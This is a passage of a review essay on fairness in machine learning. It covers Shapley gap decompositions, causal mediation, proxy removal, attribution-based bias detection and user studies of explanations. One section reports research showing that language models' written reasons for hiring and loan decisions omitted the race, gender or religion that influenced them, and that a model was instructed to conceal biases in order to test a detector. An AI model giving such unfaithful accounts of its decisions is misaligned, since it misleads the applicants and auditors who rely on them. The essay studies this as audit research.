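*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses Shapley values twice on a real dataset, the Adult data. It first treats men and women as the players and calculates how much each group contributes to a measure of the model's performance. It then divides each group's contribution among the inputs. The difference between the groups' contributions is zero exactly when the model meets the chosen fairness criterion, such as equal opportunity. The paper adds tests of statistical significance, so that a regulator can tell whether an input's contribution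 could easily be due to chance.

Their model used age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status to predict who earned more than $50,000. It correctly identified a larger share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women. Converted to percentage points, their breakdown of that gap is:

| Input | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Age | +22 |
| Weekly hours | +14 |
| Years of education | +3 (not significant) |
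| Marital status | −15 |
| Total | 24 |

Marital status narrowed the gap because it did more to help the model identify high-earning women than high-earning men. In the experiment by Begley and colleagues, it was a major contributor to the gap in demographic parity. The two studies used different models and inputs as well as different measures. But a policy maker who read the Begley study might remove marital status to help women, while one who read the other study might keep it for the same reason.

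Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried four alternatives to the Shapley value that satisfy some of the same axioms. Marital status significantly narrowed the gap under three of them but had no significant effect under the fourth. The size of the contributions also varied a lot, with age contributing 41 points instead of 22 under one alternative. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the five rules, which protects against one unusual result but does not establish which division is right.

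### Why a large contribution need not be a cause

In the loan model with the 12-point gap, marital status contributed 8 points because the model favoured married applicants and more of the men were married. The preference for married applicants is a fact about the model, but the breakdown does not explain why more of the men were married, and the right response depends on the reason. Married couples might tend to apply in the husband's name, the bank might advertise to different groups of men and women, or the way it records marriages might create the difference.

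Sarpong and Commey say that the error of reading attributions as causal effects is pervasive in applied papers. An analyst needs an explicit causal model to make a claim about causes in the world. Such a model can divide a gap into a direct effect of sex, an indirect effect through *mediators*, and a spurious part due to *confounders*. A mediator is influenced by sex and in turn influences the outcome. A confounder is associated with both sex and the outcome but is not caused by sex. For example, *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) divides a 10.4-point gap in income into about 1.5 points of direct effect, 3.2 of indirect effect and 6 that are spurious.

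The results depend heavily on which variables the analyst puts in each category. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present a tool that calculates such effects and has a language model write a report on them. They analysed the gap between men and women in the Adult data twice. (This is the gap in people's actual incomes, not in a model's predictions.)

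| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Gap in the chance of a low income | About 19 points | About 17 points |
| Direct effect of sex | About 16 points | −0.5 points |

In the second analysis, 97% of the gap was spurious, and almost all of that came from the relationship variable. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that the analysis shows "no substantial discrimination".

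That conclusion depends on treating relationship as a confounder, which is hard to defend. A person's sex comes before any marriage, and the categories "husband" and "wife" already specify it. Comparing men and women in the same relationship category can therefore mean comparing husbands with the few women, if any, whom the data record as husbands. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), which studies census data from 2018, instead treats marital and family status as a mediator. The part of the gap that runs through family status is then an indirect effect of sex, and a policy maker still has to decide whether it is unfair. Someone who read only an automated summary might not notice that the answer depended on whether these variables were treated as confounders or mediators.

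### From contribution to remedy

The obvious remedy is to remove the input that contributes most to the gap, and some software encourages this. *FairLay-ML* (2023) looks for categories, such as "wife", that influence a model's predictions and are strongly related to a sensitive attribute. It then merges them with other categories and retrains the model.

But a breakdown describes the existing model, and retraining produces a different one. If a developer removed marital status from the Adult data, the new model could recover much of the same information from the relationship feature, whose values include "husband" and "wife". In experiments on health data, *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) found that removing important inputs related to the protected attribute generally improved neither accuracy nor fairness.

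Removing proxies is more promising when the training data understate one group's success. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners. The model's gap in equal opportunity, measured on correct data, rose from 8 points to 21. The other inputs predicted sex very well (area under the curve of 0.93), so the model could learn to underrate women without using sex as an input. When they removed the inputs most closely related to sex, one at a time, the false labels widened the gap less. In two datasets with weaker proxies, even relabelling every successful member of the disadvantaged group had no significant effect on the gap.

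This matches the simulated lender, where missing defaults mattered only after the purchase score gave the model a proxy for sex. So the breakdown does not show whether the recorded outcomes are wrong, and a policy maker needs to know that before removing marital status.

Changing the inputs can also widen the gap. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, constructed an example in which the false positive rate was 25 percentage points higher in the disadvantaged group. When they gave that group the same distribution of inputs as the other group, the difference grew to 44 points, because the inputs predicted different outcomes in the two groups. In this case, a regulator who ordered a company to equalise the inputs would have increased the difference.

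A remedy that closes the gap between groups may do so mainly by making one group worse off. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied an established correction for equalised odds to their model's decisions, and the gap between men and women was no longer statistically significant. But the share of high earners whom the model identified fell from about 80% to 68%. Their figures imply that this share rose from about 60% to 66% among women and fell from 84% to 69% among men. If the prediction decided who got a loan, some women would have gained a loan because of the correction, but a larger number of qualified men would have lost one.

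Two recent methods make smaller changes than removing an input. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses attributions to choose which values in the training data to alter. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), by Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, adjusts a proxy so that it reveals less about group membership but still helps prediction. For example, a long credit history can reveal that someone is old, so a lender could cap the recorded length.

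Sharma's test for proxies checks whether one group is heavily concentrated in any range of an input's values, using a threshold that depends on the group's size. A 95% threshold for a group that makes up half the population is equivalent to a 37% threshold for a group that makes up 3%. The test would catch a category such as "wife" even if too few people were in it to contribute much to an average gap. But the test is meant to reduce the risk of disparate treatment from single inputs, and several adjusted inputs could still reveal sex in combination. After any of these changes, a regulator would need to remeasure the gap and the errors in each group, because the old breakdown would not apply to the new model.

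## Experiments on whether explanations find bias and identify the fairer model

An auditor can use attributions to find individual biased decisions or to choose the fairer of several models. A developer can use them in training to make a model rely less on a sensitive attribute. Researchers have tested all three uses, mostly since 2025, and success at one has been poor evidence of success at the others.

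### Finding biased predictions in hate-speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested all three uses on language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. Such a model can learn to treat a word like "Muslim" as a sign of hatred, and then flag harmless comments about Muslims. The researchers took comments that mention race, gender or religion from two public datasets. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the comments, and prompted three small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families to do the same.

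They measured the *individual unfairness* of a prediction by replacing the words for one group with words for another and running the model again:

$$IU(x) = \left| f(x) - \text{average of } f(x^{(g')}) \text{ over the other groups } g' \right|$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment rewritten to be about group $g'$. If a model gives a 90% probability that a comment about black people is toxic, but 60% when the comment is rewritten to be about white people, the unfairness is 30 percentage points.

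The researchers then explained each prediction with 16 versions of common attribution methods, and took the largest attribution to any word for a group. If attributions reveal bias, this number should be larger for the more unfair predictions. These are some of the correlations between the two for comments about race:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (absolute values) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
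| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT, overall size | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

*Occlusion* hides a word and records how much the output changes. *Attention* uses the weights with which the network combines information from different words. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and gradients and DeepLIFT give each of those numbers its own attribution. "Overall size" and "average" are two ways to combine these attributions into one score for the word, and an auditor could easily overlook the choice between them. The results differ because averaging lets positive and negative values cancel, which makes DeepLIFT, the method from the ventilator comparison, almost useless here.

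The better methods are good enough for deciding which predictions to check first. The researchers divided 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B in half by the size of the gradient. The average unfairness was 5.02 points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 in the other.

Occlusion has an advantage in this test, because hiding a word to see what changes is very similar to swapping it. An auditor who can list the relevant words could just swap them, which would often be faster, since occlusion has to rerun the model for every word and took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Attributions are more useful when the list is incomplete. Attributions to only a few pronouns revealed gender bias about as well as attributions to the full list of 222 words for each gender.

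An attribution method's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would find bias. DecompX, for example, was the best method on BERT at identifying the words whose removal changed the prediction most, but the correlation between its attributions and unfairness was only 0.40.

### Choosing the fairer model

For the second use, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues compared an ordinary version of BERT with six versions that developers might produce to reduce bias. They did the same for RoBERTa, and compared four prompts for each chat model. They ranked the candidates by their average attribution to words for groups, using 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. They then compared this ranking with each candidate's individual unfairness on a separate test set.

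For comparison, the researchers measured individual unfairness directly on the same 200 or 500 comments. No attribution method consistently ranked the models as well as this direct measurement, which ranked the candidates perfectly for the chat models. Attributions were also worse at picking out the fairest model and often take more computation, so the researchers recommend against using them to choose models.

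Attributions can find the unfair predictions of one model but not show which of several models is unfair. The researchers suggest this is because methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so that attributions are comparable within a model but not between models. For example, one model might have gradients twice as steep as another's for every word. Its attributions to "Muslim" would then be larger even if swapping the word changed its predictions no more than the other model's.

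Direct measurement can also fail. When the researchers tried to predict which models would have the largest gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither attributions nor the gaps in the smaller sample did better than chance. A few hundred comments may be too few to rank models by these gaps, especially when the models are similar.

The choice of measure also matters more than the choice of attribution method. The researchers trained one version of BERT on extra comments in which they had swapped the groups. Its individual unfairness for race was 0.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary version, but the gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments it missed was 18 points, compared with 10. Someone who used a perfect detector of reliance on race to choose between the models would therefore have chosen the one with the larger gap in errors.

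Researchers have used attributions to choose between lending models. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes two studies of American mortgage applications. In 2023 Agarwal and colleagues compared models by the Shapley values of race and concluded that a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) was fairer than logistic regression. In 2025 Babaei and colleagues found that race had little influence across all applications but a strong influence among those for large loans, where both models were unfair.

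Atif and Giudici then compared four kinds of mortgage model by how evenly their prediction errors fell on different racial groups. The resulting ranking differed from those given by standard fairness measures. All four models failed a statistical test of fairness, so a regulator who approved a model only because it ranked as the fairest would have approved one that failed the test.

### Using attributions in training

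Attributions did better as a training signal. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's mistakes, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the model's average reliance on words for groups, as measured by an attribution method, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight.

With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the racial gap in BERT's rate of missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell by only one point. Most other attribution methods also reduced this gap. But when the researchers set the penalty to reduce the racial gap in accuracy, that gap rose from 1.6 points to 3.3.

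They chose $\alpha$ by measuring accuracy and fairness together on separate data. An earlier study chose it by accuracy alone and got worse results, and the researchers think this explains the difference. If so, the algorithm can use the attributions to decide what to change, but fairness must be measured directly to find out whether the change helped.

Training against an attribution method can also make that method less useful to an auditor. Attention became much worse at finding biased predictions, particularly in models whose training had penalised attention to words that refer to groups. Occlusion and the methods based on overall size still worked. A regulator should ask which attribution method a developer used in training and audit the model with a different one.

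### Attributions and gaps in census data

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions reflect gaps in outcomes when the inputs are columns in a table. They trained random forests to predict high incomes from three sets of American census data: the 1994 Adult data, and 2023 data from California and Louisiana. They explained 50 or 100 predictions for each group and type of outcome, averaged the explanations within each group, and compared the averages.

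The experiments used LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations. For DiCE, the number below is the percentage of explanations for women that changed the person's sex, minus the same percentage for men.

| | Adult (1994) | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women in favourable predictions | 16.5 points | 10.8 points | 25.6 points |
| LIME: difference in attribution to sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
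| SHAP: difference in attribution to sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| DiCE: difference in changes of sex | 43 | 10 | 16 |
| Gap after removing sex from the inputs | 15.2 points | 6.4 points | 12.9 points |

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal outcomes come with similar signs in the explanations. This is true in that every method found some difference between men and women. But only LIME put the three models in the same order as their gaps, and with only six possible orders, this could easily be luck. All three models had significant gaps, so the experiment cannot show how often the explanations would wrongly indicate that a fair model is biased.

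The order of the SHAP values makes more sense as a ranking of how much each model uses sex. Removing sex reduced the gap by 1.3 points in the Adult data, 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana, which is the same order as the SHAP values, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. In the Adult data, marital status and relationship took the place of sex, much as they did in the network that Begley and colleagues trained. A regulator who preferred the smallest SHAP value would have ranked the Adult model first, even though its gap was larger than California's.

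Removing race also had mixed effects, narrowing the gap between white and black people in favourable predictions by about ten points in Louisiana but widening it slightly in the Adult data, from 9.9 points to 10.2.

The averaging method also affected what the explanations showed. With absolute values, LIME rated sex about equally important for men and women in the Adult data. Only the signed averages showed that sex raised men's predictions and lowered women's.

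### Explanations before and after a fairness correction

A developer who has corrected an unfair model may offer its new explanations as evidence that the correction worked. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) examined how much a correction changes the explanations. They trained four kinds of model on each of three datasets: urinary tract infections in young children, reoffending (the COMPAS data), and bleeding in patients who take blood thinners. They then retrained each model with a constraint that pushed it towards equalised odds for Black and non-Black people.

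They ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value before and after the correction, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. With seven inputs, as in the infection data, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.96.

| | Infections | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
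| XGBoost (another tree-based model) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings sometimes changed by different amounts for different groups. For the neural network that predicted infections, the correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for other children.

Anderson and Visweswaran describe many of these changes as statistically significant, but their test does not support this. The test measures only whether the two rankings are related at all, and they treat a failure to prove a relationship as proof of a difference. By this standard, even the correlation of 0.93 for infections counts as a significant change. The correlations are more informative than the test, although some of the reordering might have happened even if they had retrained the models without any fairness constraint.

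The most useful result for a regulator is that the explanations reveal little about whether the correction worked. For reoffending, every model's departure from equalised odds was at least 31 points before the correction and at most 6.5 points after it, yet the SHAP ranking for logistic regression barely changed. Someone who compared only the rankings would probably have concluded that the correction did very little.

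The neural network for infections had the opposite problem. Its ranking changed a lot and its gap shrank, but the reported figures imply that it caught only 2 of the 138 infected children in the test data, compared with 73 before the correction. A model that misses nearly every infection misses them at nearly the same rate in both groups, so it comes close to equalised odds but is useless to doctors. This failure would show up in the error rates, but not in the fairness measure or the explanation.

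### When language models give reasons in words

Lenders and employers can now ask a language model to assess an application and explain its decision. The explanation is easier to read than a list of attributions, but the same model writes it, possibly without drawing on what determined the decision.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of how to check whether a model's explanations reveal its bias. They asked GPT-3.5, by then an old model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

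Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a similar test on newer models with real résumés. They changed the names to suggest a different race or gender and told the models not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias with simple prompts. But adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

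The stated reasons did not reveal any of this. The researchers searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing the apparent race or gender reversed the decision, but the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases.

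A larger test suggests that silence is common but not universal. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Their automated method works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions.
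2. It writes two versions of each application, for example one with a male name and one with a female name.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether the decision flips more often in one direction than in the other.
4. Another language model reads the reasons in the flipped cases. If no more than 30% cite the characteristic as a factor, it counts as an unstated influence.

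These are the unstated influences of gender and of race or ethnicity. The ranges are differences in acceptance rates, in percentage points.

| Task | Favours women | Favours minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 |

In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 reached opposite decisions on two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one and as acceptable in the other. Across all loan applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasons in only 12.4% of the cases where the sentence about religion changed the decision.

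Some of the explanations that don't mention race may be accurate even though the decision flipped, because small changes in wording can flip a borderline decision arbitrarily. The evidence that race influences the decisions is that more of them flip in one direction than in the other, which can't be seen from a single explanation.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned characteristics such as race much more often than the other models. One characteristic related to race appeared in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a response can mention race without correctly reporting its influence. In loan decisions, Grok's responses often mentioned an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant.

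Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to have certain biases. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was instructed to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was instructed to state. The real applications are a harder test, because rewriting a name can change more than the intended characteristic. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested characteristics for reasons like this.

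Auditors also need to look beyond race and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) varied candidates' characteristics for 177 occupations across 29 models. The models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than those without disabilities. The study measured these differences from the models' decisions alone.

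### Asking the model whether it was biased

An auditor could also ask a model directly about bias. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B its own decisions about 4,000 comments and asked whether stereotypes had influenced them. The 86 decisions it flagged were among its fairest, with an average unfairness of 0.07 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the same decisions somewhat better. The 399 it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Dividing the decisions by the size of the gradient was still a far better way to separate fair decisions from unfair ones.

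Two studies of financial decisions, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), compare language models' stated reasons with SHAP values. Checking these reasons is sensible, but SHAP is not a neutral standard, because its results depend on how the analyst fills in missing inputs. According to the attributions in *Accept or Deny?* (2025), the loan's identification number was a major influence on most decisions for American loan data. Either the models were using a meaningless number or the attributions were wrong, and rerunning the models with different identification numbers would show which.

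*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models justify their decisions better for some demographic groups than for others. If so, people in the groups given worse justifications would find it harder to challenge a refused application.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, its internal calculations might be a better source. Karvonen and Marks ran open models on short texts about people of different races and averaged the models' internal activity for each race. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $u$, that represents race inside the model. They then changed the internal activity $v$ for each new résumé:

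$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The term $v \cdot u$ measures how far the activity lies along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two races. The edit moves every candidate's activity to the midpoint along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A second edit does the same for gender.

This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below one point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

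The experiment is good evidence that the internal representation of race affected the decisions, because editing the representation changed the decisions. But the edit is a way to correct bias, not to detect it. The researchers learned that the models were biased, and that the edit had worked, by comparing interview rates. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which a bank or regulator using a commercial model may not have.

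Detecting bias from internal activity is harder. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a characteristic from the activity. In an example from *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the same probe on the same model has an area under the curve of 0.70 on one set of sentences and 0.55, close to guessing, on a smaller set with fewer references to demographic groups. An auditor who used the smaller set could wrongly conclude that the model has no bias. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) finds that information about race and ethnicity is spread across many internal features, which differ between models, so a probe for one feature could miss the others.

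A probe can also find a bias that does not affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studies biases about occupations that models encode internally but do not directly express in ordinary tasks. These biases may be worth knowing about, since a different prompt could bring them out, but finding them does not show that anyone has received an unfair decision.

### Which uses the evidence supports

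The evidence supports using attributions to decide which of a model's predictions to investigate first, if the auditor has checked the attribution method on that kind of model. It also supports using them in training, if the developer measures errors and gaps between groups afterwards. Both conclusions depend heavily on one study of hate speech, so they may not hold for lending or hiring.

The evidence does not support using attributions to choose the fairer model. With the same data, measuring unfairness directly worked better and often took less computation. For language models, a regulator should vary the sensitive attribute across many realistic applications and compare the decisions. A stated reason that mentions race is worth following up, but the omission of race is not evidence that it had no influence.

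## How people judge fairness when shown explanations

An accurate explanation can still fail if its reader draws the wrong conclusion. A regulator might overlook a proxy, accept a large attribution to sex as reasonable, or reject a model that treats men and women equally well. Researchers have tested how people react to explanations of biased models, mostly by paying online workers to judge defendants, borrowers or job candidates. The workers often noticed when a model used race or gender, but this did not reliably make their decisions fairer.

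### Explaining predictions of reoffending

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge a simple model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. Some workers saw a version trained on the raw data, which predicted higher risk for African-American defendants than for otherwise identical white ones. Others saw a version trained on data that the researchers had altered to remove most of this difference.

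Each worker considered six defendants, made a prediction about each, then saw the model's prediction with an explanation and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. For two of the six, race was decisive in the raw-data model, meaning that a change of race would have reversed the prediction. Each worker saw only one style of explanation:

| Style | What the worker saw | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus or minus signs for the weight of each input | How the model weighs its inputs, but not clearly which cases turn on race |
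| Demographic | The share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, with the predicted outcome | Possible problems in the data |
| Sensitivity | Changes to the defendant that would reverse the prediction | Cases where race was decisive |
| Case-based | The share of past defendants with identical records who had the predicted outcome | Predictions with little support |

On average, workers rated the raw-data model less fair, and they gave lower ratings where race was decisive. The sensitivity and case-based styles, which explain a single prediction, revealed the race-related difference better than the two styles that describe the whole model.

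Sensitivity explanations are counterfactuals, so they showed workers directly when race was decisive. The case-based style may instead have worked because the model was barely confident in those cases (52% on average), so similar defendants would often have split almost evenly between those who reoffended and those who didn't. One worker complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom just over half had reoffended, which is a sensible objection to a weak prediction but has nothing to do with race.

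A third of the workers considered race a fair or neutral input for predicting crime, and these workers did not rate the raw-data model as less fair. The special advantage of sensitivity explanations for that model was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for such views, so the evidence for it is weaker. Workers who already trusted machine learning rated predictions as even fairer when the explanation described the whole model. Two regulators with different views could likewise read the same attributions and disagree about whether the model is fair.

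The experiment tested whether people notice when a model uses race to make its predictions, but not whether they can detect unequal error rates, which none of the four explanation styles reported.

### Loan decisions with gender or a proxy

A proxy is harder to notice because the reader has to know what it stands for. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations in a study of 350 American workers from Prolific, another website for paid studies.

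The researchers started with real loans from the lending site Prosper. The records did not include gender, so they assigned one to each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a university, including some women's colleges. They then trained models that used either gender or university, along with real information about the loans. Both kinds of model favoured men.

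Each participant saw gender or university, but never both, and went through four steps:

1. They judged whether ten applicants would repay on time, with the model's prediction for each. The model predicted repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed.
2. They rated whether the model was fair across genders, on a five-point scale.
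3. They read a *bias disclosure*, which told them that the model had favoured men and failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also got a *correlation disclosure*, a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with American postcodes and race as the example.
4. They judged ten more applicants and rated the model again.

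The table gives the effects of explanations at the first step, then the changes after the disclosures. An asterisk marks a result that wasn't statistically significant. The last column is women's approval rate divided by men's, which was 0.67 for the model alone.

| What was added | Input shown | Fairness rating | Women approved | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Gender | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
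| Explanations | University | +0.11* | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | Gender | −0.29* | +6 points* | +0.09* |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | University | −0.21* | +3 points* | +0.04* |
| Both disclosures, no explanations | University | −0.42 | +8 points* | +0.06* |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | Gender | −0.01* | +8 points | +0.09* |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | University | −0.43 | +7 points | +0.10 |
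| Both disclosures, with explanations | University | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

Explanations that showed gender made participants much more likely to call the model unfair. Yet the same participants approved fewer women, about two fewer for every three participants. When the model's bias worked through university, explanations did not help participants notice it, and participants still approved fewer women.

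Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction, and the participants' comments support this. Without explanations, people judged universities by their own impressions, and one said they had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some followed the model and described women's colleges as bad. Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

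Some of the apparent agreement may have been indecision, because the researchers counted neutral answers as agreement with the model, and some participants who recognised the bias gave neutral answers. Explanations also raised accuracy slightly, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. But the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, so participants who followed a model that marked women down would tend to look accurate. The study found that decisions became less fair as measured by demographic parity, but it did not compare outcomes for men and women who would repay.

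The disclosures helped most when participants also had explanations of the university model, but it is unclear whether the combination was essential. The groups without explanations were smaller, so their changes were less likely to reach statistical significance, and the ratio for the gender model rose by 0.09 with or without explanations. Every participant also answered questions about gender and fairness before the second set of loans, which alone could have changed their decisions.

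The most important comparison is between participants who had both explanations and disclosures and those who had neither. The first group was better at recognising bias, but its ratio of approval rates was not significantly different, with estimated differences between −0.03 and +0.03. The disclosures roughly made up for the harm the explanations had done. Groups of 45 to 69 people may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

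Goyal and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 study by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin of bids for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

### The same advice with different explanations

In the loan study, a biased model influenced people's decisions. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) kept the model's advice the same and changed only the explanation. The participants, 600 members of the public recruited through Prolific, read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a five-pence bonus for each correct answer. Recruiters use software for similar judgements when they search for candidates online.

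The researchers trained two models. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". They chose 14 biographies for which both models gave the same advice. The advice was wrong for six of the people, and every error matched a gender stereotype. Both models classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw only the advice, and the other two also saw LIME explanations that highlighted the words behind it.

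| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. No group did much better than someone who always followed the advice, who would have been right 57% of the time.

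Participants who saw gendered words overrode the advice 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas. They became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. This halved the gap in the table, but only because the model's mistakes happened to follow stereotypes. If the mistakes had gone against stereotypes, the same response could have widened the gap.

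The job-related words had the opposite effect. They made the advice look reasonable, and participants corrected fewer of its mistakes about men. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations changed which mistakes people made without helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Perceived fairness and measured fairness

The two models in that experiment gave the same advice about the same 14 people, so any measure of outcome fairness would have scored them the same on those cases. Participants still rated one model a point fairer than the other. Someone who cares about process fairness can defend the difference, because "husband" is a bad reason to call someone a teacher. But a regulator who took the higher rating as evidence of more equal outcomes would have been wrong.

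Participants who rated the system least fair overrode 52% of its advice, compared with 31% among those who rated it most fair. As fairness ratings fell, people overrode both correct and incorrect advice more often. They trusted the system less overall but were no better at finding its mistakes.

Other studies suggest that fairness ratings often respond to things unrelated to whether a model is fair. Deck and colleagues cite these examples:

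- In work by Avital Shulner-Tal and colleagues, ratings depended mainly on whether the decision was favourable. People tended to consider an unfavourable decision unfair whatever the explanation.
- Alessa Angerschmid and colleagues found that explanations could increase perceived fairness even when the scenario had presented the system as unfair.
- Jean-Marie John-Mathews studied how well explanations reveal an unfair incident, and found that providers have an incentive to choose the least revealing one because it attracts fewer complaints.

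Knowing more about AI may not make people more sceptical. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot with about 60 participants, found that those with more knowledge and experience of AI tended to rate the decision process as fairer. Fairness ratings correlated at 0.78 with trust in the decision-maker but only 0.23 with how understandable people found the explanations. The sample is small, but the results do not support the idea that technical knowledge alone would protect a regulator from misplaced confidence.

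People's views can change when they learn about outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Julian Nyarko and colleagues in which people's views of sensitive inputs could shift once they learned that excluding such inputs can make disadvantaged groups worse off. In another study they cite, by Galen Harrison and colleagues, people came to favour including a sensitive input when they heard that it equalised error rates. An attribution chart shows neither effect, so a reader's first reaction to a bar labelled "race" may change once they see the error rates.

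### Avoiding unwelcome explanations

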